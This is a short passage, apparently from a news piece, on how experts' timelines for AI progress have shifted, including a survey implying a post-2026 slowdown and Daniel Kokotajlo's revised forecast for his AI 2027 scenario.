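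The experts' two answers together imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. The survey results don't show whether they expected it because of limits on data, reasoning or compute, or out of caution. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

People who expect very fast progress have also revised their dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his forecast back by a few years when progress fell short of it, according to Transformer, and then brought it forward by 11 months.
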